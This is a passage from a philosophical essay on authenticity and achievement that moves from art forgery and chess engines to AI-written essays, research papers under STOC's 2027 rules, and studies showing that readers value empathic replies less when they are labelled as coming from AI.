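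His confession did not change how the paintings looked. The philosopher Alfred Lessing therefore argued that being a forgery makes no aesthetic difference. He did think forgeries lacked originality, because painting like Vermeer was nothing new in the twentieth century. The writer Arthur Koestler thought it was confused or snobbish to pay a fortune for an original but have no interest in a copy one could not tell from it.

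Lessing's point about originality doesn't cover every forgery. Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, imagines Georges Braque selling his own cubist paintings as works by Picasso. The paintings' style would have suited their time, but they would still have been forgeries.

Dutton replies to Koestler that a work of art is partly a performance, something a person has done under certain limitations. In his example, a listener admires a pianist's speed and control on a new recording, then learns that the pianist played at practice tempo and an engineer sped up the tape. The sounds are the same, but the listener's enthusiasm disappears. Dutton thinks the listener is right, because succeeding at the piano partly means producing the notes with ten fingers. A forgery is wrong because it likewise misrepresents what someone achieved.

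Dutton does not object to speeding up recordings openly. Listeners would then praise the engineer for the tempo, which is a different achievement from the pianist's but not necessarily a lesser one.

Irvin doubts that we can judge how good a work is by the artist's achievement. Suppose we learned that an admired painter had been losing her sight and had worked through a small magnifying glass, holding the rest of the canvas in memory. We would admire her more and blame her less for a mismatch between two parts of the picture, but the mismatch would still be a flaw. This is a strong objection to the claim that achievement makes a painting better. It is a weaker objection to Dutton's explanation of why the listener felt cheated, since the listener had been admiring a pianist as well as the sounds.

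Irvin also defends some of what Koestler calls snobbery. People who are still learning to look at paintings have to rely on artists and experts who probably see more than they do, so a great name is a reasonable guide to what deserves attention. An undetected forgery can then teach them the wrong lessons about many other works. For example, Dutton, drawing on the philosopher Nelson Goodman, says that Van Meegeren's later fakes looked less and less like Vermeers, but each new one seemed genuine because experts had already accepted the earlier ones.

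Goodman also makes a subtler argument. Suppose laboratory tests have shown which of two paintings is the forgery, but you can't see any difference. Goodman says that knowing which is which already makes an aesthetic difference for you, because it gives you a reason to look harder and train yourself to tell them apart. He does not conclude that the forgery is worse. The encyclopedia entry *Art, Authenticity in* objects that he confuses an aesthetic difference with an aesthetically relevant one. The training also has no purpose if a copy is so exact that nobody could ever learn to see a difference.

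Goodman's argument has little force for most AI output, because two copies of the same sentence or chess move have no subtle differences to discover, as two paintings might. Goodman himself treated painting differently from music, where any correct copy of a score is as genuine as the composer's own. So if it matters who wrote a letter, the reason must be something other than its wording.

### Difficulty and achievement

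Dutton assumes that achievements are worth admiring. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, explains why they might be. In her account, someone achieves something when they competently go through a difficult process that ends in a product, even if the product has no value. Climbing Everest is an achievement although being at the top has no value in itself, while getting there by helicopter hardly counts as one. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm. Because competence is required, winning at chess counts as an achievement but stumbling on a result in complete confusion does not.

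Bradford explains the value of achievements through perfectionism, the theory that it is good to exercise characteristically human capacities. Difficult work exercises the will, and competent work exercises reason. One objection is that washing clothes by hand would then be a valuable achievement, and people should throw away their washing machines. Bradford accepts that washing by hand would have some value, and points out that people bake bread and brew beer at home when they could buy better. But she adds that most of us have more valuable achievements to spend our time on.

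Hirji (2018) offers a more serious objection to Bradford's view in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, using an example adapted from Virginia Woolf. William and Judith, a brother and sister in Elizabethan England, are equally gifted poets. William gets an education and time to write, and produces classics. Judith has to do housework, faces ridicule, and writes some middling sonnets. On Bradford's view, Judith's achievement has more essential value than William's because she had to overcome more. It also has more than it would have had if her life had been easier and she had written much better poems. Bradford can reply that William's poems have other kinds of value, and that we tend to overlook how remarkable it was for Judith to write at all.

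Hirji answers that most of Judith's effort went into getting the opportunity to write, whereas William's went into the writing. Judith showed great determination but lost the chance to develop her talent. Hirji therefore values achievements because people exercise many different capacities in them, some of which show best in a fine product or in effortless skill. Nomy Arpaly, reviewing Bradford's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, likewise asks about a poet who writes superb short poems in bursts of inspiration. The poems would be difficult for almost anyone else to write, but this poet exercises hardly any will in writing them.

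Hirji's version seems better, because it explains why we regret Judith's obstacles instead of counting them in her favour. On either account, someone who types one line and receives an excellent novel has achieved very little, but someone who spends months directing a model, rejecting drafts and reworking the plot may have achieved a good deal, though that is a different achievement from writing the novel alone. As with the espresso in the swamping problem, the effort behind the novel doesn't make it any better to read.

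### Watching people play chess

Chess engines have been far stronger than the best human players for about two decades, but people still follow human tournaments. Broadcasts often show an engine's assessment beside the board, so viewers may know that a winning move exists while the player is still looking for it. Organisers also stream matches between engines, which play better moves, but these matches have far fewer viewers.

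Dutton reports the philosopher Kendall Walton's remark that a believer may see the hand of God in the Grand Canyon, but making it would hardly be an achievement for a God that powerful. Similarly, a chess engine's brilliant sacrifice can be as beautiful as a grandmaster's, but it is less impressive because the engine finds it so easily. Viewers also want to know how a particular player copes with fatigue, time pressure and a rival.

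Some of this may be habit. Fans have followed the players' careers, and a generation that grew up with engine matches might enjoy them more. But habit does not explain why a viewer who enjoyed a brilliant game would feel cheated on learning that the winner got moves from a hidden engine. The moves are the same, but the viewer was wrong about who found them, like the listener in Dutton's piano example.

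In correspondence chess, players have days for each move. The main international federation lets them use engines, so using one deceives nobody. The skill lies in deciding which lines to analyse and when to distrust the engine.

### Schoolwork

A teacher sets an essay on the causes of a war to make the student read, compare explanations and notice where an argument fails, not to get another essay on the subject. Arpaly imagines a pill that gives someone all the knowledge they would gain by writing a dissertation. Anyone who took it would miss only the achievement, but a student who hands in an AI-written essay usually misses the knowledge as well.

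Students still needn't do every part of the work themselves. Hirji's distinction between two sources of difficulty is useful here. A student writing a history essay in a second language may spend half the time on grammar, which teaches little history. If AI corrects the grammar, the student has more time for the argument. In a language course, the same help would remove the point of the exercise. In almost any course, a student loses very little by using software to format a list of references.

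Effort is therefore a poor measure of what a student has learned. A better test is whether the student can now do something they could not do before, such as defend the essay's argument or apply it to another war. A student who reads a good AI explanation and then works through a new case alone might do better on this test than one who spends ten hours rearranging other people's sentences.

Teachers also use essays to give marks, which universities and employers use to choose between applicants. An AI-written essay makes the mark misleading even if the student had already learned the material.

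### Papers as evidence of understanding

Researchers read a paper to learn its result, but they also use it to judge its authors when they hire, promote or invite people to speak. It hardly matters who wrote a machine-checked proof when they only want the result, but it matters a great deal when they are judging the author.

AI can make a paper weaker evidence that its author understands a problem, even if the paper's theorem is just as true. Suppose that half the candidates for a job understand a certain problem. Of those who understand it, 80% could produce a strong paper on it, compared with 5% of the others. A strong paper then raises the probability that its author understands the problem from 50% to 94%. If AI lets 60% of the others produce an equally strong paper, the same paper raises the probability only to 57%.

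In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference has changed its rules for 2027 in response. Each submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

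The previous two conferences each drew about 800 submissions. In November 2026, the public list for 2027 showed 1,665, despite the new limit. The increase does not show how many authors did not understand their papers, since AI also helps authors who understand theirs.

To continue the example, suppose that 90% of the candidates who understand the problem can record a convincing explanation, compared with 15% of the others. A strong paper and a convincing video together raise the probability that a candidate understands the problem to about 89%. This assumes that people who can produce a paper without understanding it are no better than others at faking the video, but they may be better, because a model that can write the paper can also write a script for the author to rehearse. Live questions are harder to prepare for than a recorded explanation.

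In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees should consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. A long list of recent papers would then count for little, and a committee would have time to ask about each selected work. This would put some good researchers at a disadvantage because they explain their work badly, especially under pressure or in a foreign language. A committee can reduce that disadvantage by also asking for written answers, but it then has to make sure that the candidate wrote them.

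### Kind words under two labels

Readers of a sympathy message may care more about the writer's attitude towards them than about the writer's skill. In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues tested whether readers respond to the supposed writer as well as the words. Across nine studies, 6,282 participants received AI-written replies about emotional situations in their own lives. The researchers labelled some replies as coming from a person and others as coming from AI.

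Participants rated the replies labelled as human as more empathic and supportive, and those replies gave them more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. The result held across different reply lengths, delays and language models. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised caring about participants and sharing their feelings. Some participants suspected that AI had helped with a reply labelled as human, and they rated it lower too, although nobody had told them to consider the possibility.

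People also preferred emotional responses from a human when they could choose. Some were willing to wait days or weeks for a reply from a person rather than get one immediately from a chatbot, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*.

Since AI had written the replies, their wording cannot explain the difference. One explanation is prejudice against machines. Another is that readers also take a sympathetic reply as a sign that somebody cares, and an AI label removes that sign. Perry has since developed the second idea in a paper on empathy as a signal. As *Why your brain doesn't trust robot hugs* (2026) explains it, people learn from human empathy where they stand in someone else's social world, and they cannot learn this from a chatbot's reply.

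The second explanation fits better with the finding that the label mattered most for replies about shared feeling and care. A general dislike of AI should also have lowered the ratings of replies that mainly showed understanding. But prejudice probably plays some part. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine wrote the text* describes a study of therapy transcripts in which people, once they knew the true sources, rated the human transcripts much higher for empathy, and also for factual correctness and professionalism. Who wrote a statement doesn't affect whether it is correct, though a reader who can't check it may reasonably trust a trained therapist more.

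The studies by Rubin and colleagues measure what people prefer and how they feel, which is not quite the same as what is good for them. The participants who felt most supported wrongly believed that a person had written to them. If only feelings count, the false label did them good, but if Nozick is right about the deceived man, they lacked what they were pleased to have. The experiment cannot settle that disagreement, since both sides predict the same ratings.

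AI replies may still be worth having even if people prefer human ones. Someone awake and frightened at three in the morning may have to choose between a chatbot and nobody. To find out whether the chatbot helps, researchers would have to compare people who used it with people who had no one to talk to, and follow both groups long enough to see how they coped.

### When everyone knows that AI did the work

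Disclosing that an AI did the task removes the deception in all these cases, but something can still be lost. A student who writes "AI wrote this" at the top of an essay is being honest, but hasn't learned what writing it would have taught them. The disclosure helps the teacher, who can then set another task.

Labelling work as AI-generated matters more when the work is used as evidence about a person. A hiring committee that knows AI found a candidate's proof will not credit the candidate with finding it. The committee can still give credit for choosing a good question or recognising that the answer mattered, if the candidate did either. But it loses a convenient way to judge people and has to spend time on another. STOC accepts this tradeoff in its rules by allowing AI and asking for a separate explanation.

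Relationships are the most mixed case. A printed greeting card can please the person who gets it, even though everyone knows the sender did not write the verse, because the sender remembered them and chose the card. An AI-written letter of condolence could work in the same way if the sender chose the words, meant them and was open about using AI. A message sent automatically when a death appears in a company's records could not, even if the wording were identical. The label "AI" applies to both letters, so saying what the person did would be more useful.

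Hidden use of AI also harms people who write their own messages. In a statement published by the British Friends of the Hebrew University, Perry warns that as people come to assume every message is AI-generated, messages may no longer seem sincere. The participants who suspected AI help already reacted this way. If this becomes common, a friend who spends an evening writing a condolence letter could get no more credit than someone who generated one in ten seconds. Labels would protect the friend only if most people who used AI admitted it, and people who want to appear to have made the effort have a reason not to.
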